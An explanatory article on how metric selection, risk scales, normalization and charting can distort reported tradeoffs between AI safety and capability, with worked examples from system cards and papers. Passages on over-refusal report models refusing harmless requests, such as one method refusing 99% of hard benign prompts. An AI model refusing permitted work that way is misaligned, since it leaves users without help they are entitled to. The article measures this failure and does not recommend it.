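# How Visualization and Normalization Choices Distort Reported Alignment Tradeoffs

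## Alignment tradeoffs and the steps from scores to a figure

An alignment tradeoff is a gain on a safety or alignment metric that comes with a loss on a capability or helpfulness metric, or the reverse. Alignment means getting an AI model to behave as its developers intend, which for a chatbot includes declining to help with serious crimes. Capability means what the model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or writing working code. For example, a round of safety training might cut the share of dangerous requests a model helps with from 20% to 5%, while its score on a mathematics test drops from 80% to 76%.

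Developers and researchers usually publish such results as a figure or a ranked table. To make one, they have to decide which tests to include, how to average unlike quantities and what sort of chart to draw. Two people who make these decisions differently can start from the same scores and lead readers to opposite conclusions about which model is better, or to different estimates of how much safety training reduced capability.

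### Basic terms

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the capability that a model loses because its developer trained it to be safer. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) it is the difference between two scores on the same set of general tests:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D)$$

Here D is the set of tests, Φ is a model's score on D, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the same model afterwards. In the example above, the tax is 80 − 76 = 4 percentage points. The difference is negative when the safer model is more capable; *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls this an "alignment subsidy".

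*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper to use the term "alignment tax", reported both gains and losses from alignment. It aligned models with a prompt that cast them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On coding evaluations, the prompt made smaller models significantly worse and models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly, but details of the test's formatting affected scores much more than the prompt did.

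Researchers measure different kinds of loss from alignment. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a comparison across languages, uses "safety tax" only for lost reasoning ability and "safety cost" for any loss of usefulness on harmless queries. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the capability lost in reaching a fixed safety target, either as a drop in performance on a fixed set of tests or as the training compute equivalent to that drop. One model can therefore have several different loss figures, all correctly computed. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the published evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together but does not support assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

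The harmful-response rate is the share of test prompts to which a model gives an answer that the evaluator counts as harmful. For example, 10 harmful answers to 200 prompts make a rate of 5%. A model that refuses every request has a perfect rate of 0% but is useless, so evaluators also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that contains the word "kill".

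A figure that omits over-refusal can hide a large difference between methods. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), two training methods, LPA and LAT, produced comparable harmful-response rates on the HarmBench benchmark, so a chart of those rates alone would make them look about equal. On a set of difficult, harmless prompts, however, the LPA model refused 66% and the LAT model refused 99%, compared with 53% for the base model.

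A metric's orientation is whether higher values are better or worse. Higher is better for accuracy on a mathematics test and worse for a harmful-response rate. For a refusal rate, it depends on the prompts. One figure in *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take audio input, uses a red downward arrow for an unwanted drop in refusals of harmful requests and a green one for a welcome drop in refusals of harmless requests.

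One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A model with 85% accuracy and a 3% harmful-response rate dominates one with 80% accuracy and the same harmful-response rate. The Pareto frontier is the set of models or methods that no other in the comparison dominates. In a typical example, *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) plots the gain on the targeted value against the side effects on the model's other values for six checkpoints from each of two methods, and joins each method's undominated points with a dashed line.

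### Models X and Y

Consider two invented models and six metrics, all running from 0 to 1 with higher values better.

| Model | Each of three capability metrics | Each of three safety metrics | Plain average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Neither model dominates the other, since X is better on capability and Y on safety, so both are on the frontier. A third model with 0.5 on all six metrics would not be on the frontier, because Y dominates it. The averages of X and Y are equal: (3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.6. The scores alone don't determine a winner, so anyone who draws a figure in which X or Y wins has added a judgment, perhaps without noticing, about how much capability a given amount of safety is worth.

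Even the division into safety metrics and capability metrics is a convention. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) remark that safety "is itself an aspect of performance", since nobody wants an unsafe agent. They use "performance" for whatever more specific quality trades off against safety in a given case, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability. An evaluator could reasonably file over-refusal under either heading, because it makes a model less useful and safety training causes it. A developer must often pick a single design from the frontier, as Shah and colleagues also point out, and knowing where the frontier lies does not settle which one to pick.

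### Six steps from scores to figure

Statisticians who rank countries on many indicators have faced the same problem for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) divides their work into ten steps, and turning model scores into a published figure follows a shorter version of that process. Some figures need even fewer steps, such as a scatter plot of two raw metrics, which skips normalization and aggregation.

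1. Choose the metrics and the models. The judgment concerns what matters and who belongs in the comparison. Drop one of the three safety metrics, and X's average rises to 0.66 while Y's stays at 0.6. Add a fourth safety metric on which each model repeats its usual safety score, and X's average falls to 0.56. The panel, meaning the set of models in the comparison, matters as well: take Y out, and the model with 0.5 on everything joins X on the frontier. According to the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, defining the concept and its indicators may take up to two thirds of the total time.

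2. Orient them. The usual practice is to turn metrics round where necessary, so that higher always means better. X's safety scores of 0.3 may have started as harmful-response rates of 0.7, and Y's 0.6 as rates of 0.4. Someone who forgets to turn them round and averages anyway gets 0.8 for X and 0.5 for Y. Mostly this step is bookkeeping, but a metric such as the overall refusal rate has no good direction until somebody decides which refusals were right.

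3. Choose a scale. A fall in the harmful-response rate from 2% to 1% is a fall of one percentage point and also of one half. A company that expects a million dangerous requests may care most about the 10,000 fewer harmful answers, and an engineer comparing two filters may care most about the halving. The judgment is about which differences deserve to look large.

4. Normalize. Normalization means rescaling different metrics so that they can share an axis or enter one average. Somebody has to decide what counts as zero and what counts as full marks. Under the common min–max method the worst model in the panel gets 0 and the best gets 1, so with only X and Y in the panel, Y's respectable 0.6 on capability turns into 0.

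5. Aggregate. Any average has weights, and equal weights are a choice too. The European Commission guide tells builders of an index to consider whether a surplus on one indicator may make up for a deficit on another; for AI models, that means whether skill at mathematics can offset harmful answers. Some weights arise by accident. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the reported over-refusal rate is the average over two test sets, one of 962 prompts and one of 214. If the two sets count equally, each prompt in the smaller set has about four and a half times the weight of a prompt in the larger. *SAHOO* (2026) uses a ratio instead, capability gained divided by alignment lost, and under a ratio a large gain at a large cost can get the same number as a small gain at a small cost.

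6. Draw. What remains is the type of chart, the limits of the axes, the order of the metrics and whether to show uncertainty. The judgment is about which comparison a reader should make first and how exact it should look.

The OECD handbook treats building an index as closer to a craft than to the application of agreed scientific rules, and warns that a choice at one step can affect the others. McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020), in *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, give an example from national energy statistics. A line chart of total energy use across countries shows a steep fall in 2012, while a chart of the mean from the same data shows a steep rise. Both are artefacts, because many countries had no entry for 2012 and the ones that did were all OECD members, which use more energy than the rest. The gap arose during data collection, but it became a false trend only through aggregation.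 A league table of AI models runs the same risk if some models lack scores on some tests.

### Three ways a figure can fail

A figure can misstate the data. The bars may not match the numbers, a legend may reverse the meaning of its colours, or an average may include a harmful-response rate, like the 0.8 for X above, that hasn't been inverted so that higher is better. Anyone with the raw scores can find these mistakes by checking the figure against them.

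A metric can also fail to measure what it is named for, and careful plotting can't fix that. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued the faults in 700 public uses of data, describes people who cite high turnout among registered voters as a sign of electoral irregularities. The turnout figure is correct, but it measures participation and registration practices.

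*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows that safety metrics have the same weakness, using five popular benchmarks of harmful behaviour. All five draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer (a language model that judges the responses, together with its instructions) and ran all 25 combinations on 13 open models. They generated each response once and gave the same text to every scorer, so any disagreement came from the scoring. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the harmful-response rate was 0.97 under the benchmark's own scorer and about 0.12 under the JailbreakBench scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as harmful, while the JailbreakBench scorer looks for specific harmful detail.

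That pair is the extreme case, and the other three scorers gave rates between 0.29 and 0.45 on the same prompts. The choice of benchmark also changed the order of the models. With the ForbiddenQuestions scorer left out, models at the safe and unsafe ends of the ranking mostly kept their places, but the rank of one model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine positions. Even if an evaluator plotted any of these rates to scale and labeled the plot clearly, a reader would still not know what counted as "harmful".

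Choices of scale, normalization, aggregation and drawing mostly cause trouble by making an accurate figure easy to misread. For example, a bar chart that correctly shows X and Y both at 0.6 can easily lead a reader to think the two models are much alike. McNutt and colleagues call a chart a "mirage" when a quick look supports a message that a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis would undermine. Software that detects misleading charts tends to miss this problem. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) provides a set of charts for testing such software. The set covers 12 kinds of design fault but excludes charts that mislead only when paired with a particular claim. An unusual design is also not always a fault. According to Fu and colleagues, an altered axis is not wrong in itself, but it misleads when it distorts the relationship the reader is supposed to judge or when its maker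 does not explain it well enough.

False readings of charts do not depend much on broken design rules, at least on social media. Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, examined 9,958 Twitter posts with charts about the COVID-19 pandemic. Charts that broke a common design rule, such as by cutting off part of an axis, appeared in 11% of the posts with a reasoning error and in 13% of the posts without one. However, the researchers looked for reasoning errors only in posts that argued for something, so a chart that misled people under a neutral caption would not have counted.

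Lisnic and colleagues had also tried judging deceptiveness directly. Four people rated the same 400 posts, but they agreed so little that the team turned to the text of the posts instead. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.24, and its inventor recommends discarding results below 0.667. The raters noticed different features of the charts and disagreed about how much the usual design guidelines matter. Inspecting a chart is evidently a poor way to find out whether it misleads, and experiments in which people read charts provide better evidence.

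## The scale on which a safety rate is reported

Some useful experiments on how presentation affects readers involve no chart, only different wordings of the same numbers. For example, a drop in the harmful-response rate from 2% to 1% can be described as a fall of one percentage point, a halving, or a shift of about 0.70 in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. All three descriptions are correct, but the one a developer publishes may affect whether a reader thinks a round of safety training was worth the loss of capability.

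### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

Let p₀ be the failure rate before training and p₁ the failure rate afterwards. A failure is a harmful answer on a safety test or a wrong answer on a capability test.

$$\text{fall in percentage points} = 100\,(p_0 - p_1)$$

$$\text{failure ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

$$\text{fall in log-odds} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

The odds of failure are the failures divided by the successes, so a failure rate of 2% has odds of 2 to 98. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns equal multiplications into equal steps. On this scale, a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1% is a step of 0.70, the same as a drop from 50% to about 33%.

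Medical researchers call the difference between two rates the absolute risk reduction, and that difference divided by the starting rate the relative risk reduction. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* points out that the relative reduction is 50% whether a risk falls from 10% to 5% or from 2% to 1%.

Suppose safety training cuts a model's harmful responses from 2% to 1% and lowers its accuracy on a set of tasks from 85% to 80%, so task errors rise from 15% to 20%. The log-odds of a harmful response fall by about 0.70, from ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.892 to ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.595. The log-odds of a task error rise by about 0.35, from ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.735 to ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386.

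| Scale | Harmful responses, 2% to 1% | Task errors, 15% to 20% | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1 fewer | 5 more | The cost is five times the gain |
| Failure ratio | 0.5 | 1.33 | Harm halves while errors rise by a third |
| Log-odds | 0.70 lower | 0.35 higher | The gain is twice the cost |

The failure ratio and the log-odds agree here because, when failures are rare, the fall in log-odds is close to the natural logarithm of the failure ratio. The ratio here is 2, which has a natural logarithm of 0.693, and the exact fall in log-odds is 0.703. The difference grows as failures become more common.

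### Percent safe and percent harmful

Ratios also depend on whether one counts failures or successes. In the example, safe responses rise from 98% to 99%, an increase of about 1%, and correct answers fall from 85% to 80%, a decrease of about 6%. By ratios of successes, the loss in accuracy is therefore almost six times the gain in safety. Percentage points and log-odds don't have this problem. Swapping "safe" for "harmful" only changes the sign of the log-odds, as *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* notes.

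Developers report both compliance rates and violation rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a March report on the model's safety tests, estimates that 99.9534% of its outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million outputs. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put the newer model's harassment rate at about 0.056% of conversation turns, or 560 per million. Readers have to subtract 99.9534 from 100 to see that GPT-5.5's estimated violation rate is higher. Even then, the comparison is unreliable because OpenAI used conversations from a different model's traffic each time and warns of significant biases in the estimates.

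In July 2026 Anthropic used both conventions in one summary of its Opus 5 model. It reported a harmless-response rate, where higher is better, next to an over-refusal rate, where lower is better.

The choice of scale matters most for models that already do well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The increase is only 3.56 percentage points, but the rate of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of what it was, and the log-odds of robustness rose by 2.9.

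### Hard prompts and representative prompts

The GPT-5.4 card gives two harassment rates for the same model, one about 450 times the other. On deliberately hard prompts, 21% of responses broke the policy, compared with an estimated 0.0466% on prompts representative of ordinary use.

OpenAI built the hard set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, because its older tests had become too easy to show progress. The company warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. For the representative set, OpenAI took deidentified user conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each, and labeled the results automatically. The estimate leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, so it expects fewer violations in actual use.

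| Harassment violations | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Failure ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 19.0% | 21.0% | 1.11 | 0.13 worse |
| Representative prompts | 0.0559% | 0.0466% | 0.83 | 0.18 better |

On harassment, the newer model did worse on the hard prompts and better on the representative ones. Sexual content showed the same split: violations rose from 3.9% to 6.7% on the hard prompts and fell from 595 to 471 per million on the representative ones. Both results can be true, since a model can improve on everyday conversations while getting worse on hard ones. The harassment differences may also be noise. OpenAI describes the two models as generally on par on the hard prompts, with significant improvements only on nonviolent illicit behavior and self-harm, and it uses the representative estimates mainly to check for large declines.

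A developer can use the hard set to check whether a new model has fixed known weaknesses and the representative set to estimate how often violations will occur in use. Applying the hard-prompt rate to a million ordinary outputs would give an estimate of 210,000 harassment violations instead of 466.

### How people respond to the wording

Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, tested almost exactly the 2%-to-1% example on Swedish general practitioners. The doctors, polled by keypad at lectures, imagined themselves as patients. 68% said they would take a drug described as cutting their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, but only 18% said they would take one described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. In a second pair of questions, 86% said yes to a 33% reduction in risk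 and 16% to a rise from 97% to 98% in the chance of avoiding death.

The design can't show which part of the wording made the difference. The 50% version gave no starting risk, and the other version used survival instead of death and absolute instead of relative numbers. The same doctors also answered both questions, always in the same order.

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, ran a better-controlled test. They randomly assigned 2,978 online volunteers to one of six descriptions of the same benefit from statins, cholesterol-lowering pills. The benefit was a 30% relative reduction in a 6% ten-year risk of heart disease. Of those shown the relative reduction, 74% chose the pills, compared with 51% to 56% for the five absolute formats.

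Beforehand, the volunteers had rated how much they minded heart disease, the cost of the pills and having to take one every day. The relative format was more persuasive whatever their priorities. Among people who were fairly unconcerned about heart disease compared with the burdens of treatment, the predicted share choosing pills was 66% with the relative format and 46% with the absolute ones. Among people who were much more concerned, the shares were 84% and 63%.

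Other experiments mostly had similar results. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of health studies, covers 17 comparisons of relative reductions with absolute formats. The relative format made people more willing to act in 14 of them, and the other three showed no significant effect.

The choice between percentages and frequencies seems to matter less. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a companion review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), found that people judge a probability as equally likely whether it is written as a percentage or as a rate such as "10 in 100". But the "1 in X" format made a probability seem larger or more worrying in 16 of 22 findings. If these results hold for AI, "466 per million" and "0.0466%" should make about the same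 impression, and "1 in 2,150" should look worse. However, the review's examples of rates, such as 12 in 100 and 2.5 per 1,000, are much larger than the harassment estimate. Benda and colleagues found too few studies to compare percentages with frequencies as ways to present differences between two probabilities.

Readers probably also get different impressions from percent safe and percent harmful. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that a bad outcome seems more likely to people when they read the chance that it will happen than when they read the chance that it won't. Four of the eight main comparisons showed this effect, and the other four showed none.

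An earlier review, *Evidence-based risk communication*, concluded that absolute numbers help people understand risks more accurately than relative reductions do, but many people misread both. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) told 101 Brazilian dentists about a hypothetical gum disease. Of every 100 patients, 4 would lose several teeth without treatment, 3 with treatment, and 2 with treatment plus antibiotics. The dentists then estimated how many patients in 100 each treatment would save from this loss. The correct answers were 1 and 2. Only 31% of the dentists who saw absolute numbers got both right, compared with 25% of those who saw relative reductions. In the absolute group, 45% made gross overestimates, of 20 patients or more, compared with 69% in the relative group.

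Common wrong answers in the absolute group were 97 and 98. Those dentists credited the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them anyway. A reader who sees "99% safe" after safety training can make the same mistake if they aren't told that the model was 98% safe before.

Odds may be even harder for a general audience to understand. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 trial with 329 participants, reported that people found a medical test's results less comprehensible in an odds-based format than as frequencies, yet rated the test as more accurate.

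None of these experiments used AI safety rates, and people who read system cards may be more comfortable with numbers than the average patient. But the wording also affected doctors and dentists, who work with risks every day, so it probably affects AI researchers too.

### Matching the scale to the question

A harmful-response rate is a share of dangerous requests, while accuracy is a share of ordinary tasks, so estimating harm in actual use requires multiplying each absolute rate by the number of requests of that kind. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, then over a million requests the training in the example prevents 10 harmful answers and causes 49,950 additional task failures, or about 5,000 failures for each harmful answer prevented. If one request in ten is dangerous, the figure drops to 45. The "five times" in the table is correct only when dangerous requests and ordinary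 tasks are equally common.

Whether fewer unsafe responses are worth more failed tasks depends on how bad each kind of failure is. A developer might accept 5,000 failed homework problems to keep one person from getting working instructions for a nerve agent, but probably not to prevent one insult.

The volume of use matters even when a violation rate is low. In *Nines of safety* (2021), the mathematician Terence Tao proposes counting the nines in a safety rate, so that 99% has two nines and 99.9% has three. He cautions that the number of nines falls as more people are exposed to a risk, or are exposed for longer. If harassment violations occur at random at a rate of 466 per million outputs, someone who receives 1,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of seeing at least one violation.

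The failure ratio is often more informative for comparing methods. A filter that blocks half of all harmful answers lowers a 20% failure rate by 10 points and a 2% rate by 1 point, but its failure ratio is 0.5 in both cases. However, the harassment results show that a ratio may not hold for a different set of prompts, and a ratio alone doesn't show how many failures there were. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehavior as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That could mean a drop from 5,000 flags to 2,500 or from 10 to 5.

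Log-odds are best for tracking progress near a ceiling, especially when some metrics are near 50% and others near 100%. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 51% and a rise from 98% to 99% are both one percentage point, but the second removes half of the remaining errors. In log-odds, the rises are 0.04 and 0.70. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic axis has a similar effect.

Log-odds exaggerate trivial differences near zero, which makes them a poor scale for estimating harm. A fall from two harmful answers per million to one is a shift of 0.69, almost the same as a fall from 2% to 1%, yet over a million dangerous requests it prevents one harmful answer instead of 10,000. Equal shifts in log-odds are not equally valuable, so the 0.70 and 0.35 in the example do not show that the training was worthwhile. The stretching near zero is useful, however, to developers who want to know whether a method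 is still reducing failures. Rare failures also add up, since one per million is 1,000 harmful answers in a billion requests.

Measurement error is a more serious problem, because log-odds and failure ratios magnify it along with real progress. In the March card, GPT-5.2 Thinking failed on 7.7% of the hard prompts about nonviolent illicit behavior and GPT-5.4 on none, one of the two improvements that OpenAI called significant. In the April card, GPT-5.2's failure rate in the same category was 0.7%. OpenAI cautions that such values can change with later versions of a model and with variation in the tests. The two figures for GPT-5.2 differ by seven percentage points but by a factor of eleven, and GPT-5.4's rate of zero has no finite log-odds. When failures are this rare, a ratio or a log-odds shift means little without the underlying counts and an estimate of their uncertainty.

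## Normalizing scores so that metrics can share a scale

Percentage points, failure ratios and log-odds each describe a change in a single metric, but an average combines several metrics, often with different units. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis et al., 2025) tested Google's Gemini and Meta's LLaMA models on legal and general language tasks. Some tasks were scored by accuracy from 0 to 1, and for others a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. In a plain average of the two, a half-point rise in the grade would count as much as a rise in accuracy from 50% to 100%.

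Normalization puts both metrics on a common scale, usually 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. It also sets an exchange rate, the number of raw points on one metric that count as much as one raw point on the other. Few published figures include that rate, but readers can calculate it from the formula and the raw scores.

### Why evaluators normalize

Even when every metric is a percentage, averaging the scores without normalizing them gives more weight to the metrics on which the models differ most. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on an Italian language model, gives scores for eight models on several tests. Scores run from 0 to 86.7 on AIME26, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and from 82.3 to 93.9 on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems. Two models can therefore differ by up to 86.7 points on AIME26 but only 11.6 on GSM8K, so a ranking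 based on the average of the two tests depends mostly on AIME26.

If the models really differ a lot on hard mathematics and hardly at all on easy mathematics, it may be right for the hard test to determine the result. Giving every metric the same spread is also a judgment, and it can make a trivial difference decisive.

### The common methods and their assumptions

In the formulas below, s is a model's raw score on one metric, with higher values better.

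**Correction for chance** subtracts the score that a model would get by guessing:

$$s' = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

Here b is the expected score from random guessing. On a four-choice test b is 0.25, so a raw score of 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 33%. The formula assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or picks among all the options at random. A model that identified the right answer to a third of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 50% on average. A model that could only rule out two wrong options on every question, and guessed between the other two, would also average 50% and get the same normalized score of 33%.

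*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) uses this correction to compare models trained on different collections of web text, because its tests have different numbers of answer options. Moving the zero point also changes every ratio between scores. Training on its best Arabic collection gave an average score of 0.161, compared with 0.154 for the baseline, which the paper reports as a 4.5% relative improvement. If all the tests had four answer options, those averages would correspond to raw accuracies of 37.1% and 36.6%, a relative improvement of 1.4%.

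The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face has since archived, adopted the correction in its second version, which began evaluating models in June 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* argues that raw averages gave a false idea of which tests were hard. By raw scores, MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, was among the two hardest. After the correction, GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, took its place because most models scored close to chance on GPQA. Hugging Face also acknowledges that the correction amounts to reweighting the tests in the final average. One raw percentage point becomes 2 points on a two-choice test, 1.33 on a four-choice test and 1 on a test with written answers.

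Hugging Face illustrates the effect on rankings with two imaginary models. The first scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-choice test, and the second scores 10 and 40. The first has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Hugging Face says the second should win because both models are about as good as guessing on the two-choice test. The formula alone keeps the first model ahead, since it turns 52 into 4 and 40 into −20, making the averages 2 and −5. The second model wins, 5 to 2, only if the evaluator also sets below-chance scores to zero.

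The baseline can be uncertain as well. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a member of the leaderboard's team told the user Ilyasch2 to set b to one divided by the number of options, separately for each subtask. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, another user, recojt, pointed out that the questions in one subtask have two to five options. The team replied that it assumed five. With that baseline, a model that guesses at random on the subtask will get a normalized score above zero.

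**Division by the top score** gives the best model in the panel 100% and every other model a percentage of that:

$$s' = \frac{s}{\max(s)}$$

This method fixes only the top of each scale and leaves the bottom at a raw score of zero, even if no model scores near it. Benchmarks therefore still contribute unequally, although Ciarfaglia and colleagues, who use the method, state that it makes them contribute equally whatever their original range. After the division, AIME26 scores run from 0 to 100 and GSM8K scores from 87.6 to 100. The spread on AIME26 is 8.1 times that on GSM8K, up from 7.5 times in the raw scores.

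**Min–max normalization** fixes both ends:

$$s' = \frac{s-\min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}$$

Comparing min–max scores across metrics assumes that the distance from the worst model in the panel to the best is worth the same on every metric. *SciCore-Mol* (2026), which describes a language model with added chemistry modules, uses min–max scores for a radar chart, after inverting error metrics so that higher is better. How an evaluator inverts a metric can change the models' scores. Suppose three models have harmful-response rates of 1%, 2% and 4%. Subtracting each rate from 100% and then applying min–max gives 1, 0.67 and 0. Taking reciprocals first gives 1, 0.33 and 0.

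**Z-scores** measure how many standard deviations a model is from the average of the panel:

$$s' = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the panel's mean on the metric and σ its standard deviation. This normalization assumes that one standard deviation is worth the same on every metric. Every model in the panel affects μ and σ, whereas min–max depends only on the lowest and highest scores.

**Fixed references** replace the panel's worst and best scores with a lower value f and an upper value h that the evaluator chooses:

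$$s' = \frac{s-f}{h-f}$$

Correction for chance is the case where f is the guessing score and h is 1. The evaluator assumes that going from f to h is equally valuable on every metric.

**Ranks** keep only the order of the models. With n models and no ties, the model in position r gets

$$s' = \frac{n-r}{n-1}$$

A model's win rate on a task is the share of the other models that it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all tasks. A lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40 points.

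All six methods keep the order of the models on each metric. A model therefore can't lose to one that it Pareto-dominates, as long as every metric has a positive weight and the evaluator doesn't clip extreme scores, which can create ties. Normalization can change which of two models wins only when each is better on at least one metric, as in an alignment tradeoff.

### How a third model can change the winner

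Suppose model A scores 80 on capability and 90 on safety, and model B scores 84 and 88. B is 4 points better on capability and A is 2 points better on safety, so B should win if one capability point is worth more than half a safety point. B wins 86 to 85 on the plain average.

Model C is weak but fairly safe, scoring 60 on capability and 86 on safety. With C added, min–max normalization uses a capability range of 24 points (60 to 84) and a safety range of 4 points (86 to 90).

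- A gets (80 − 60) / 24 = 0.833 on capability and (90 − 86) / 4 = 1 on safety, an average of 0.917.
- B gets 1 on capability and (88 − 86) / 4 = 0.5 on safety, an average of 0.75.

A wins. Replacing C with model D, a capable but unsafe model that scores 78 on capability and 40 on safety, shrinks the capability range to 6 points and widens the safety range to 50.

- A gets (80 − 78) / 6 = 0.333 and 1, an average of 0.667.
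- B gets 1 and (88 − 40) / 50 = 0.96, an average of 0.98.

B now wins easily, even though A's and B's scores haven't changed. C and D are worse than both A and B on both metrics, so nobody would have a reason to pick C or D.

The exchange rates explain the reversal. Under min–max, one raw point on a metric adds one divided by that metric's range. One capability point is therefore worth this many safety points:

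$$\frac{1/\text{capability range}}{1/\text{safety range}} = \frac{\text{safety range}}{\text{capability range}}$$

With C in the panel, the rate is 4/24, or 0.17. With D, it is 50/6, or 8.3. Replacing one losing model with another makes capability 50 times as valuable relative to safety. With no third model, the rate is 2/4, which is the break-even value, so A and B tie. Min–max gives a tie whenever only two models are compared and each wins on one of two metrics, however large or small their leads.

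The other methods give the following results for the same scores. The z-scores use the population standard deviation. The chance correction treats capability as a four-choice test and leaves the safety scores unchanged.

| Method | A and B, with C in the panel | A and B, with D in the panel | Safety points per capability point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85 and 86 | 85 and 86 | 1 in both |
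| Correction for chance | 0.817 and 0.833 | 0.817 and 0.833 | 1.33 in both |
| Division by the top score | 0.976 and 0.989 | 0.976 and 0.989 | 1.07 in both |
| Min–max | 0.917 and 0.75 | 0.667 and 0.98 | 0.17 with C, 8.3 with D |
| Z-scores | 0.87 and 0.44 | 0.24 and 1.00 | 0.16 with C, 9.3 with D |
| Ranks | Tie | Tie | No constant rate |

Z-scores have the same problem, because D's low safety score inflates the standard deviation as well as the range. Dividing by the top score gives stable results in this example only because neither C nor D has the top score on any metric. Ranks also depend on which models are compared. A third model with 82 on capability and 70 on safety would rank between A and B on capability and make B the winner. If it had 70 on capability and 89 on safety instead, it would rank between them on safety and make A the winner.

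Min–max can also give a lot of weight to noise. If each safety score comes from 200 prompts, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points. Chance alone could then account for much of the 4-point safety range in the panel with C, yet safety still contributes half of the index.

### A gap that did not narrow

Ciarfaglia and colleagues compare EngGPT2 with Google's Gemma-3-12b by average raw score and by an average of scores divided by the top score. In their table, EngGPT2 leads by 7.2 points on both averages, 66.9 to 59.7 before the division and 76.2 to 69.0 after it. These scores do not support their report that the performance gap "narrows substantially" after normalization, or their conclusion that the two models are effectively on par.

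Those averages cover different tests. Gemma has no score on HumanEval, a coding test, and the method skips missing values. HumanEval is one of EngGPT2's weakest results, so it lowers EngGPT2's average but not Gemma's. The table below gives EngGPT2's lead over Gemma with and without HumanEval. For comparison, it also gives the lead under min–max normalization, which sets the worst of the report's eight models to 0 and the best to 100.

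| Method | EngGPT2's lead, using all available scores | EngGPT2's lead on the seven shared tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Division by the top score | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Min–max | −0.5 | 5.7 |

Dividing by the top score increases EngGPT2's lead on the shared tests. Min–max normalization over all available scores puts the models almost level, with Gemma slightly ahead. This is mainly because EngGPT2's HumanEval score is the lowest in the panel and becomes zero, while Gemma has no HumanEval score. EngGPT2's raw lead comes entirely from two competition mathematics tests, AIME25 and AIME26, where it is 30 and 36.7 points ahead. On the other five shared tests combined, it is 13.5 points behind.

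Dividing by a top score below 100 enlarges every difference on that test, so if one model is ahead on every test, its average lead must grow. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B beats EngGPT2 on all eight tests, and its lead grows from 20.1 points to 23.3. When each model wins some tests, as with EngGPT2 and Gemma, the average gap can grow or shrink. Points are also not quite the same unit before and after the division, so a change in the gap is weak evidence about whether one model has become more competitive.

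### Showing plain and normalized scores together

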